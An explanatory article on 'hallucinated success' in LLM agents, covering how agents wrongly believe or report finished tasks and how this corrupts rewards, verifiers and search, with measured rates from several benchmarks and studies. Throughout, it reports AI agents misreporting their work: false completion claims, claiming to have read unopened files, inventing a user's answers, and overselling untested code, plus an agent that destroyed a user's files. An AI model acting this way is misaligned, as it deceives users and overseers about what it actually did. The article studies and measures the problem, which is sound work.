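# Hallucinated task success in LLM agents and its effect on rewards and search budgets

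## What it means for an agent to be wrong about having finished

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how text continues. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools, such as a database interface, a web browser or a robot arm, so that its text can change things in the world. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate computers. These agents sometimes treat a job as finished when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, although the airline's database has no record of one.

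Such a case is a *hallucinated success*, in which an agent believes or reports that a task, or some part of it, is complete when it isn't. Advani calls this "false success". It harms the customer, and it also affects the people who build agents. Developers train agents on rewards for finished work, and they search for solutions to hard tasks by letting agents make many attempts and keeping whichever seems to have worked. Both practices depend on knowing which attempts did work. If developers rely on the agent's own report, they reward it for refunds that nobody received, and the search continues from steps that failed.

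### The agent loop and the airline example

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and emits a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The full record of one run, including the reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a *trajectory*.

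The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the world is in a true state *s*ₜ, which the agent cannot see directly, so the agent keeps a belief state *b*ₜ, its own picture of the world. From *b*ₜ and the goal it forms a plan and turns it into an action *a*ₜ. The environment then returns a reward *r*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ. The agent observes something of the new state and updates *b*ₜ to *b*ₜ₊₁.

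The reward in this model depends on the true state *s*, not on the agent's belief *b*. A designer who scores the agent's own account of its progress is using *b* where the formula requires *s*. The model also allows an action to have no effect. Lin and colleagues give the example of a command to turn off the lights that fails 10 percent of the time because of network delays or system errors. An agent that assumes the lights are off because it sent the command, without checking them, will be wrong one time in ten.

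Suppose an airline agent has five things to do for a customer: identify the customer, find the booking, cancel it, refund the fare and send a confirmation. Each is a *subgoal*, a condition that must hold before the task can be finished. The *environment state* consists of the facts that the agent's actions should change. Here, it is the rows actually recorded in the booking, payment and mail systems, whatever the agent says about them. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and has agents serve customers played by another language model. *τ-bench* has no separate airline tool for refunds or e-mail, and the refund follows from the cancellation. The example adds both tools so that every subgoal has its own call.

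A *reward* is a number that scores a run or a step. In τ-bench, it is the product of two factors, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the single outcome that the customer's wishes and the airline's rules allow. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a later study that also uses the benchmark, describes the database comparison as valuable because it removes subjective judgement from the scoring.

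A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a claimed success, such as the database comparison, a unit test, or a second language model that reads the trajectory. A verifier can err by accepting a failure or by rejecting a success. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. If 50 attempts fail and the verifier accepts 10 of them, the rate is 20 percent, regardless of how many successes it accepts.

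Verifiers are also used in search, where an agent tries several continuations from the same point, or several whole attempts, and keeps the one that scores best. The *search budget* limits the attempts, calls, tokens or time the agent may use. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, counts everything the agent does against the budget, including observations and computations, and counts failed operations as much as successful ones.

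Yao and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimates are 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that completes the airline task in one of four trials has a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 and a pass^2 of 0. A high pass@k helps search only if someone can tell the successful attempts from the failed ones. Suppose three runs use 40 calls each and the agent reports success in all three, but only one customer gets a refund. The reports imply 40 calls per success, but the *cost per real success*, the total budget used divided by the number of tasks actually completed, is 120 calls.

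### Completion, belief, report and credit

Four things can differ from one another at each subgoal. On the refund step, *actual completion* is whether the airline has paid the money back. The agent's *belief* is whether it treats the refund as done when deciding what to do next. Its *report* is what it tells the customer or writes in its closing message, and *credit* is the reward given for the step.

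Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a test that separates three of the four. Their agents move through simulated houses using only a camera view, receive no signal that an action has worked, and must end each episode with a report. One score, W, is 1 if the goal holds in the hidden final state. Another, B, is 1 only if the goal holds, the agent's last act is a report, and the report matches the state. Two of the models had almost the same W, 40.4 and 39.9 percent, but their B scores were 37.1 and 17.4 percent. In many episodes the second model achieved the goal but scored 0 on B because it didn't end with a correct report. Whether it deserved credit depends on whether the designer wants to reward only achieving the goal, which W measures, or also reporting it correctly, which B measures.

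Unlike completion, report and credit, belief leaves no record of its own, and philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states may represent the world but holds that carrying information is not enough to make a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters most for an agent, because it concerns whether the representation affects what the model does next, and much of what an agent does can be observed.

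*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a study of lying, provides a workable test. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. The researchers ask each question three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. In the airline example, an observer may similarly say that the agent believes the refund went through if it moves on to the confirmation e-mail, doesn't retry the refund, lists it as done in its notes, and leaves it out when asked neutrally what remains to do. Each of these signs is weak on its own. For example, an agent may move on because its instructions fix the order of the steps or because its budget is running out.

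Reasoning text is some evidence of whether an agent believes its own report, but it cannot settle the question, because the model generates it the same way it generates the report. A model's internal state can also differ from its stated judgement. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid. The probe was right 66 percent of the time on average, and the models' stated judgements 50 percent. In 32 percent of all samples, the probe was right and the statement was wrong. A false report is therefore weak evidence of a false belief, although the result does not show that the models believed one thing and said another, because a probe may extract information that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues choose not to infer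 belief and score only reports. This loses little for a reward or a search, because a procedure that credits reports will go wrong on a false one whether or not the agent believed it. Anyone who wants to repair the agent, however, needs to know more about what caused the false report.

### The ladder from intent to effect

Between wanting to refund a fare and having refunded it lie several events, and each can happen without the next.

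| Rung | What it looks like for a $300 refund | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step planned | The agent's reasoning names the refund as the next step | No call follows |
| Call emitted | The agent writes a refund call with a booking number and an amount | The tool does not exist, or an argument is invalid |
| Call accepted | The payment system returns a reference number | The request waits in a queue and later fails |
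| State changed | A new row in the ledger records a payment | The amount or the card is wrong, or the fare was not refundable |
| Goal condition met | The right card receives $300, once, and the airline's rules allow it | Nothing, for this subgoal |

A signal that reads the first rung is an *intent-level signal*, which scores what the agent says, plans or tries to do. A grader that awards a point for "now I will refund the fare" may be right that this is the correct next step, but it doesn't test whether the fare was refunded. A check of the call's format verifies only the format. The second and third rungs together depend on whether the call is an *executable action*, one that the environment can carry out in its current state, which needs its own formal definition. An *effect check* tests whether the environment state changed as the subgoal requires, and is possible only at the fourth rung.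 A *gate* is a rule that withholds reward, or permission to continue or stop, until some such check passes.

An accurate record of an agent's action doesn't show that the action was allowed. Yao and colleagues' simulated airline lets a customer cancel any booking within 24 hours. After that, an economy ticket can be cancelled only if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool does not check these rules, so an agent that cancels an ineligible ticket still gets a normal reply and changes the database. Checking only that the booking's status is "cancelled" would miss this error, but comparing the whole database with the correct outcome would catch it.

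Engineers met the same problem in computer networks long before LLM agents existed. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to a machine. This was of little use to applications because much can go wrong between delivery and action. The sender needs confirmation that the receiving machine acted on the message, which only the application at the far end can give.

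Saltzer and colleagues also describe a network at M.I.T. that checked data for errors on every hop from one gateway to the next, which led programmers to assume that transfers were reliable. The check on each hop worked, but it didn't cover copying inside a gateway's own memory, where a fault in one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand. Saltzer and colleagues recommend reading the file back from the disk at its destination, recomputing its checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and comparing that with the original, which amounts to an effect check.

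Robots show the gap between the top two rungs most plainly, because an arm can move exactly where its program sends it and still grasp nothing. Lyu and colleagues therefore use one set of checkpoints for whether the arm reached the right region and another for whether the objects ended up in the required state or relation. Their best agent reached 87.3 percent of the spatial checkpoints and 76.0 percent of the subgoals. Across all the agents, in 122 of the 491 failed attempts, the arm got to the right place but the agent either missed the subgoal or achieved it and then lost it. Software agents can also undo their own successes, for example when a careless later call reinstates a cancelled booking, so an effect check in the middle of a run does not replace one at the end.

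*Execution hallucination* is one of five types of agent hallucination in the survey by Lin and colleagues, along with reasoning, perception, memory and communication hallucinations. It covers agents that "claim to have completed certain sub-stages during the execution phase" when they have not. The survey divides it into two subtypes. In a tool selection hallucination, the agent confidently picks a tool that does not exist or is irrelevant to the step. In a tool calling hallucination, it fills in wrong or invented arguments, or leaves out required ones.

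The definition and its two types do not quite fit each other, because the definition concerns a false claim and both types concern a faulty call, somewhere around the second and third rungs. An agent that invents a booking number, reads the error message and tells the customer that it could not find the booking has made a faulty call but no false claim. A flawless refund call that the payment system accepts and then drops belongs to neither type, even though the agent's claim that "your refund is complete" is false. Here, hallucinated success means that the agent's belief or report of success does not match the environment state, however good the call was.

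### Errors that look similar

A *factual hallucination* is a false statement about the world, such as that an airline refunds every fare within two days. Published facts can refute it, but refuting an agent's claim to have refunded a particular fare requires checking the state of the booking and payment systems, which the agent's own actions should have produced. Advani similarly treats false success as a kind of hallucination, but one triggered by the agent's tool results and environment, whereas other hallucinations may come purely from within the model.

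Many failures involve no hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes actions that are wrong only because the agent lacks knowledge or plans badly from actions that contradict its instructions, history or current observations. In one case, an agent has to send new passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. When it tries to open Mark's page, it clicks the wrong place, and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. That error comes from not knowing the interface. The agent hallucinates in the next step, when it acts as if it had reached Mark's page and sends Mark's password to Mike.

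Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. An agent that wrongly believes it has issued a refund and says so is inaccurate, while one that has registered the error message and still tells the customer that the money is on its way is lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also distinguishes lying from hallucination, which people often conflate, and separates them in its measurements by giving the model a reason to deceive. The customer sees the same message in both cases. A study that only compares closing messages with databases will count both, so it should not describe its total as a count of sincere mistakes.

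In an *honest failure*, the run fails and the agent says so. Advani's examples include an agent that says it cannot apply an override and one that hands the customer to a human. In both cases the refund is still outstanding and neither agent should earn a reward for completion, but somebody knows that the refund is outstanding. Measurements of how often agents fail honestly, and how often they report a success they did not achieve, vary widely.

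An agent may also complete a task but exaggerate the work it did. For example, it may refund the right amount and add that it "double-checked the fare rules" when the trajectory contains no such check. Its report is then true about the outcome but false about the process. This is an overclaim in the everyday sense, but Lyu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a claim of success on a failed attempt, which is the reporting half of hallucinated success. They call the reverse an underclaim. They rightly count attempts that end with no claim separately. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and in 69 of those the budget ran out before it could make one, so those 69 are not evidence of either honesty or dishonesty.

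Finally, an agent can reach the correct state by forbidden means. Yao and colleagues concede that full reward in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could, for example, process a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent. This is called corrupt success. It cannot overlap with false success as Advani counts it, because corrupt successes earn a reward of 1 and false successes earn 0.

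### Hard cases

An agent can submit a refund request that the payment system accepts, even though the money won't move until the following week. Yao and colleagues' fictional airline promises refunds in 5 to 7 business days. Delta, a real carrier, typically issues refunds for domestic card purchases within 7 business days, and warns that a processed refund may then take up to two billing cycles to appear on the customer's statement. A web server can report that a request is still pending with the status code 202, "Accepted". *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines this code to mean that processing has not finished and that the request "might or might not eventually be acted upon" (text reproduced in the parlov docs).

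Whether an agent has finished depends on how the subgoal is defined. If the subgoal is "refund submitted", an agent that submits the refund and tells the customer to expect the money within seven business days has finished. If it is "money received", the same agent has not finished, and no check at the end of the conversation could confirm that the money will arrive. Under either definition, a report that the money has already arrived is false. Benchmarks usually define the goal as a database row, which is sensible but means that a refund that bounces on the fourth day still counts as a success.

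A tool may wrongly return "success", as when the payment system confirms the refund but, because of a fault, records nothing. By Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent has not hallucinated, because it was faithful to everything it saw. But its belief is false when checked against the environment state, and a reward or search should use that check because the customer still hasn't been refunded. The case therefore counts as a hallucinated success caused by the tool. The remedy is to fix the tool or check the result another way, such as by reading the ledger. A verifier that relies on the same confirmation message will make the same mistake as the agent, and their agreement will look like independent evidence.

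An agent can complete a task by luck. Suppose it fails to find the booking number, makes one up, and happens to hit the right booking. The task is done, the agent correctly believes and reports that it is, and it gets credit, so there is no hallucinated success. But the agent still hallucinated the number. This case does not fit the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, who class hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, because here the action was right. A reward that compares final states gives full credit and so reinforces guessing. Repeated trials are the natural defence, since the guess will fail on the next booking, and pass^k was designed to expose this sort of inconsistency. Reports can also be right by luck, and Chen and colleagues warn that a small gap between W and B may come from a model that claims success at every opportunity and is right whenever the task happens to be done.

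**An agent can also finish a task without knowing it.** Chen and colleagues describe an agent that turns on a lamp as asked, fails to recognise that the task is complete, and keeps wandering around the house. The agent has reported nothing false, but it uses up budget on a finished task and may undo it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) studied a related lapse by giving agents a new work order for a step they had already carried out and measuring how often they booked it again. A checklist of finished steps halved the rate, to 10 percent of replies. An instruction that named the step and told the agent not to redo it reduced the rate to 1 percent. Some agents may have repeated the step because the new order told them to, so the repeats are imperfect evidence of what they believed.

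Saltzer and colleagues point out that a sender who receives no reply cannot tell whether the system crashed or the acknowledgement was lost, and that a repeated request looks new to the network. Only the application can recognise the duplicate. If the airline's refund goes through but the reply is lost, an agent that tries again pays the customer twice unless it checks the ledger first.

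## How often agents report success they have not achieved

Published rates of false success reports range from 0.1 percent to 80 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in the denominator. Dividing by all runs lets a company estimate how many of its customers an agent will mislead. Dividing by failed runs gives the false acceptance rate a developer would get by using the agent's own report as the verifier. Dividing by success claims gives the fraction of runs that are bad among those where the agent claims success, which matters to anyone who keeps only those runs.

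### Customer service agents

Advani collected 9,876 graded runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The final environment state was correct in 8,146 runs and wrong in 1,730. For each failed run, Advani searched the agent's closing message for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "all set" or a refund followed by a dollar amount, and for phrases that signal failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani classed 616 failed runs as false successes because the message matched only completion phrases, 753 as honest failures because it matched only failure phrases, and 361 as ambiguous because it matched both or neither.

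The 616 false successes are 36 percent of the failures but only 6 percent of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of the claims were false. That figure is low largely because these agents succeeded in 82 percent of runs. An agent that made false claims in the same share of its failures, but completed only one task in ten, would make about 32 false claims and 10 true ones in 100 attempts. If all the ambiguous cases were also false successes, the share would rise to 56 percent of failures and 10 percent of runs.

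Because phrase matching is crude, Advani had 100 false-success labels and 100 honest-failure labels checked by hand against the full trajectories. The human annotator agreed with 92 and 91 of them, respectively. But this check does not remove a weakness in the rule, which labels a message a false success if it contains a completion phrase and the whole task failed, without testing whether the particular action in the message took place. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules and truthfully says the booking "has been cancelled" gets the same label as one that says so without cancelling anything. Both wrongly present the job as properly done, but only the second reports an event that never happened.

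Across the benchmark's three domains, false successes make up 45 percent of failures in airline, 48 percent in retail, and 3 percent in telecom. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the environment state. In telecom, the simulated customer can also change and check it, for instance while troubleshooting a device. Having a second party who can check the state may explain why false success is so rare in telecom. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain, has only 15 false successes, and differs from the others in more than who controls the state.

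Even if the second party is responsible for the low rate, the labels don't show how. They depend only on the closing message, so agents may have made fewer false claims, or customers may have noticed the problem and objected before the conversation ended. Either might satisfy a company, but the second would not satisfy a developer who rewards individual steps, because the agents still made false claims in the middle of the run.

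Models differ almost as much as domains. False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The share was 30 to 35 percent for the two Anthropic models and roughly 40 to 50 percent for the Gemini models and GLM-5. How often a model misleads customers also depends on how often it fails, so a model with a lower share can mislead more of them. For example, a model that fails 10 percent of its tasks and reports 60 percent of those failures as successes misleads 6 customers in 100, while one that fails 30 percent and reports 30 percent of those failures as successes misleads 9.

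### Status claims in AppWorld

Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for e-mail, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field in a database. Unit tests separately check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. A run counts as a false success if its status is "success" but the tests fail, so the agent's phrasing cannot affect the label.

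The benchmark's public results cover four agent designs, which organise the model's planning and tool calls in different ways. Two of the designs never wrote "fail", so their reports of "success" are uninformative, and Advani excluded them. The other two wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and that status was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 percent). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old, so the figure is evidence that the problem exists outside conversation but may not reflect how common it is today.

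It also leaves out the 1,042 runs in the two remaining designs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. If these count as failures, which they presumably were, false successes fall to 49 percent of failures. False successes make up 41 percent of all 3,510 runs. The same counts imply that the agents wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong in 71 percent of those cases, so selecting only the runs marked "success" would have kept mostly failures. The contrast with the 7 percent in τ²-bench arises mainly because these agents rarely completed a task.

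The share of failures that agents reported as successes fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2 percent at the lowest of three difficulty levels to 76.0 percent at the middle one and 70.1 percent at the highest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On hard tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. Because agents fail easy tasks less often, these shares do not mean that an easy task is more likely to end in a false claim than a hard one. The failures that remain on easy tasks may be mostly those in which the agent never noticed anything wrong.

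The share also differed by type of task, at 94.5 percent for Spotify tasks and 65.2 percent for Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order, than when it mostly involves looking things up.

### Reviews with unread files

Some tasks leave little in the environment to check. If someone asks for a review of 200 files, the main product is the review itself, and the only evidence of whether the agent read the files is its trajectory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured false reports about work of this kind. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. Each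 scenario has between 100 and 519 files. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set and recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find them.

Each of the twelve models ran 20 times on each scenario, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios that involved code. This left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in the command-line programs that their developers supply to customers, and the prompts asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. A file counted as "touched" if a tool showed the agent even one line that appeared in no other file in the set. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

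A language model then compared the agent's report on each incomplete run with the list of untouched files. In 409 cases the report explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it omitted the gap without making that claim. The other 152 reports admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading, and these make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

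Some of the false claims were extreme, such as Claude Sonnet 5's report that it had read all 240 proof files in full when it had opened only one. Others were more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra said truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but a reader would probably take this to mean that it had opened them all, and it had never opened 85 of them.

The judge's decisions were mostly consistent. When the researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 percent of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report had asserted completeness or only implied it. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge had a fairly easy job because the software had already identified which files the agent missed.

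Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that touched every file. Incomplete reading led to missed defects because agents almost never reported a defect without having read all the relevant lines. The false claim itself was not to blame, since agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8 percent, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot. The false claim matters after the review, because a reader who knows that 113 proofs are unread can ask someone to read them.

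Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they must delegate parts of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model directed by the main agent. In 1,200 additional runs with six models, they required delegation in half and prohibited it in the other half. Requiring it reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage without improving honesty. That is fair, but users would still see fewer misleading reports, which fell from 46 percent of runs without delegation to about 31 percent of runs with it.

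The 80 percent figure should not be treated as the rate at which agents misreport their work in general, and Smyth and colleagues themselves say their rates should not be generalised to all agentic tasks. Most people do not ask an agent to review 519 documents in one go. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favourable to that model. The tasks were feasible, however. Every set of files fitted in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, and some runs read every line.

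The other reason is that the criterion concerns the work done, not its outcome. A competent human reviewer might search 200 files for risky patterns, read 60 closely and produce an excellent brief. Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent may work this way, so an incomplete run is not necessarily a failed one. The 213 omissions are therefore debatable, because a user who wanted only the main risks may not care which files the agent skipped. The 409 explicit claims are harder to excuse, however good the brief, because the agent said it had read files that it never opened. They account for 52.8 percent of incomplete runs and 35.9 percent of all runs. These claims are hallucinated successes if reading every file was part of the job, but if the job was only to produce a sound brief, some of them are exaggerated accounts of how the agent did work it had finished.

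### Ordinary coding sessions

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, often because agents find them difficult. Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for examining AI agents, instead studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). The sessions came from Transluce's own staff and from SWE-chat, a public dataset of conversations between developers and coding agents.

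The researchers define "overselling" as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. A language model read each session and judged whether the agent had oversold its work and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into production. In one severe case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only empty answers, then made up the answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to view the page the link was on.

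Severe overselling appeared in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own. The study's headline figure of about 2 percent covers only the SWE-chat sessions. Across all 8,600 sessions in both collections, the severe rate is about 1 percent. Overselling of any degree appeared in 34.7 percent of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7 percent of Transluce's own.

People who read SWE-chat reports found a rate similar to the 34.7 percent, which suggests that the judge was not overzealous. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work, and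 57 contained three or more.

The agreement is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the studies count different things. Transluce counts claims that the agent later corrects, and treats "tests pass" as overselling if the agent never ran a test. Yang and colleagues don't consider a claim unfaithful just because a test is missing, but they do if it wrongly explains what caused a bug.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3 percent, the agent had overstated what it had accomplished. Many of these agents had done real work. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In the median case, sorting out the problem took three more messages from the user and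 about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Users caught all of these cases, so they may not resemble the ones that nobody noticed.

### Why the figures differ so much

Putting the results on a common denominator narrows the range but doesn't close it.

| Study and setting | What counts as a false report | Published rate | Share of all runs, reports or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | Closing claim of completion, wrong final state | 45–48% of failures | 10% |
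| Advani, telecom | The same | 3% of failures | 0.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld | "Success" status, failing tests | 75.8% of failures with a status | 41% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Unread files denied or left unmentioned | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 37.2% of reports | 37% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Any overselling | 34.7% of sessions | 35% |
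| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% of sessions | 6% |

Reported rates depend most on the threshold for counting a case. In the same SWE-chat sessions, the same judge found overselling about 19 times as often as severe overselling. This difference in threshold explains most of the apparent conflict between OverclaimBench and the 2 percent figure. OverclaimBench would count an agent that claims to have read 221 files after opening 175, but Transluce would not count the case as severe unless the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

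With the threshold held fixed, Transluce still found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in its own staff's sessions. The difference could come from the users, the work they assigned or the models they used, and the study does not separate these. Transluce also warns against comparing models on these data, since people give different models different jobs. Because the rate varied this much between two sets of real coding sessions, the rate on a benchmark built from demanding reviews could easily differ from both.

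The studies also have different evidence of what happened. Advani's benchmarks test the final environment state, so they can expose a false claim even when the transcript looks fine. Transluce had only the transcripts, and its researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. They also found lies by omission difficult to spot. Their count probably misses some cases in which the agent, the user and the judge were all fooled.

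Someone designing a reward or a search needs to know how often an agent claims that the main task is done when it isn't. The rate of severe overselling is too low an estimate, because severity measures harm to a user, and a reward based on the agent's report credits harmless false claims as much as disastrous ones. The rate of any overselling is too high, because it includes false remarks about side issues in sessions where the agent did what the user asked. Only Advani's studies measure something close to the needed rate, on simulated tasks. MIRAGE-Bench does not, because, as Yang and colleagues explain, it judges only an agent's next action from a fixed snapshot of a task. A high rate of unfaithful actions there does not imply a high rate of false final reports, since an agent may recover from a bad step or admit that it failed.

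### What developers report in system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. These cards now cover false reports of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

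Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This improvement does not carry over to every kind of task. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have completed a review in 39 of 100 runs.

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model may pass on a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them. Anthropic also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Those cases concern confidence in answers, not task completion, so they shouldn't be counted as false successes.

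After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. It is hard to judge the training's effect from this figure, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison. The reviews were also possible to finish, so a model that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks might not have learned to admit stopping early on a long one.

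## How a false belief about a subgoal arises and persists

An agent that wrongly treats a subgoal as done may correct itself a step later or carry the mistake through to its final report. To explain why a mistake lasts that long, we need to know what started it and why nothing corrected it. A tool may fail without showing an error, and the agent may not check the result and may treat its plan as a record of what happened. The agent may then defend the earlier claim in its later reasoning, and its training may have rewarded it for appearing to finish.

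Experiments that change only one condition give causal evidence for these mechanisms. Comparisons of runs or models that differ in many ways give only correlational evidence, and case reports show that something can happen but not how often. In every case, researchers infer an agent's beliefs from its reports, reasoning text or next actions.

### Failures that the agent does not see

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta lost a set of files to Gemini CLI, a Google program in which a language model runs commands on the user's computer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes a Mashable report that Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, had made a simple request to move some files from earlier coding work. The episode then went as follows:

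1. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and the command failed.
2. The agent went ahead as if the folder existed and ran a series of commands to move files into it.
3. The moves overwrote every file but one.
4. When Gupta asked for the files back, the agent kept trying to move them out of the folder that did not exist.
5. It told Gupta that it had failed "completely and catastrophically".

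The first three steps follow the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, and the fourth comes from a short news item by LatestLY (2025). A missing folder would explain the overwriting. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. Each later move would then give another file that same name and replace the previous one, leaving only the last file.

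All of these accounts come from *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta wrote under the name anuraag2601. The AI Incident Database links to a log of the session but describes it as "purported". The evidence that `mkdir` failed silently is even weaker, because it comes from the agent's apology, which says only that the command "likely failed silently". The apology also says that the files went to an unknown location, whereas the database says that the moves overwrote them. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can take a series of actions that depend on a folder that doesn't exist, but poor evidence of what output the agent received when the first command failed. The agent added that security constraints stopped it from searching outside the project's directory. If that was true, it may have been sending files to a place it wasn't allowed to inspect.

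Chen and colleagues provide causal evidence about hidden failures. The agents in their simulated houses normally see only camera images. In a second set of runs, the researchers added two yes-or-no signals after each action, one showing whether an object was out of reach and the other whether the path was blocked. Neither signal revealed whether the task was done. The table gives the changes for four of the ten models, in percentage points.

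| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False reports | No report before the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
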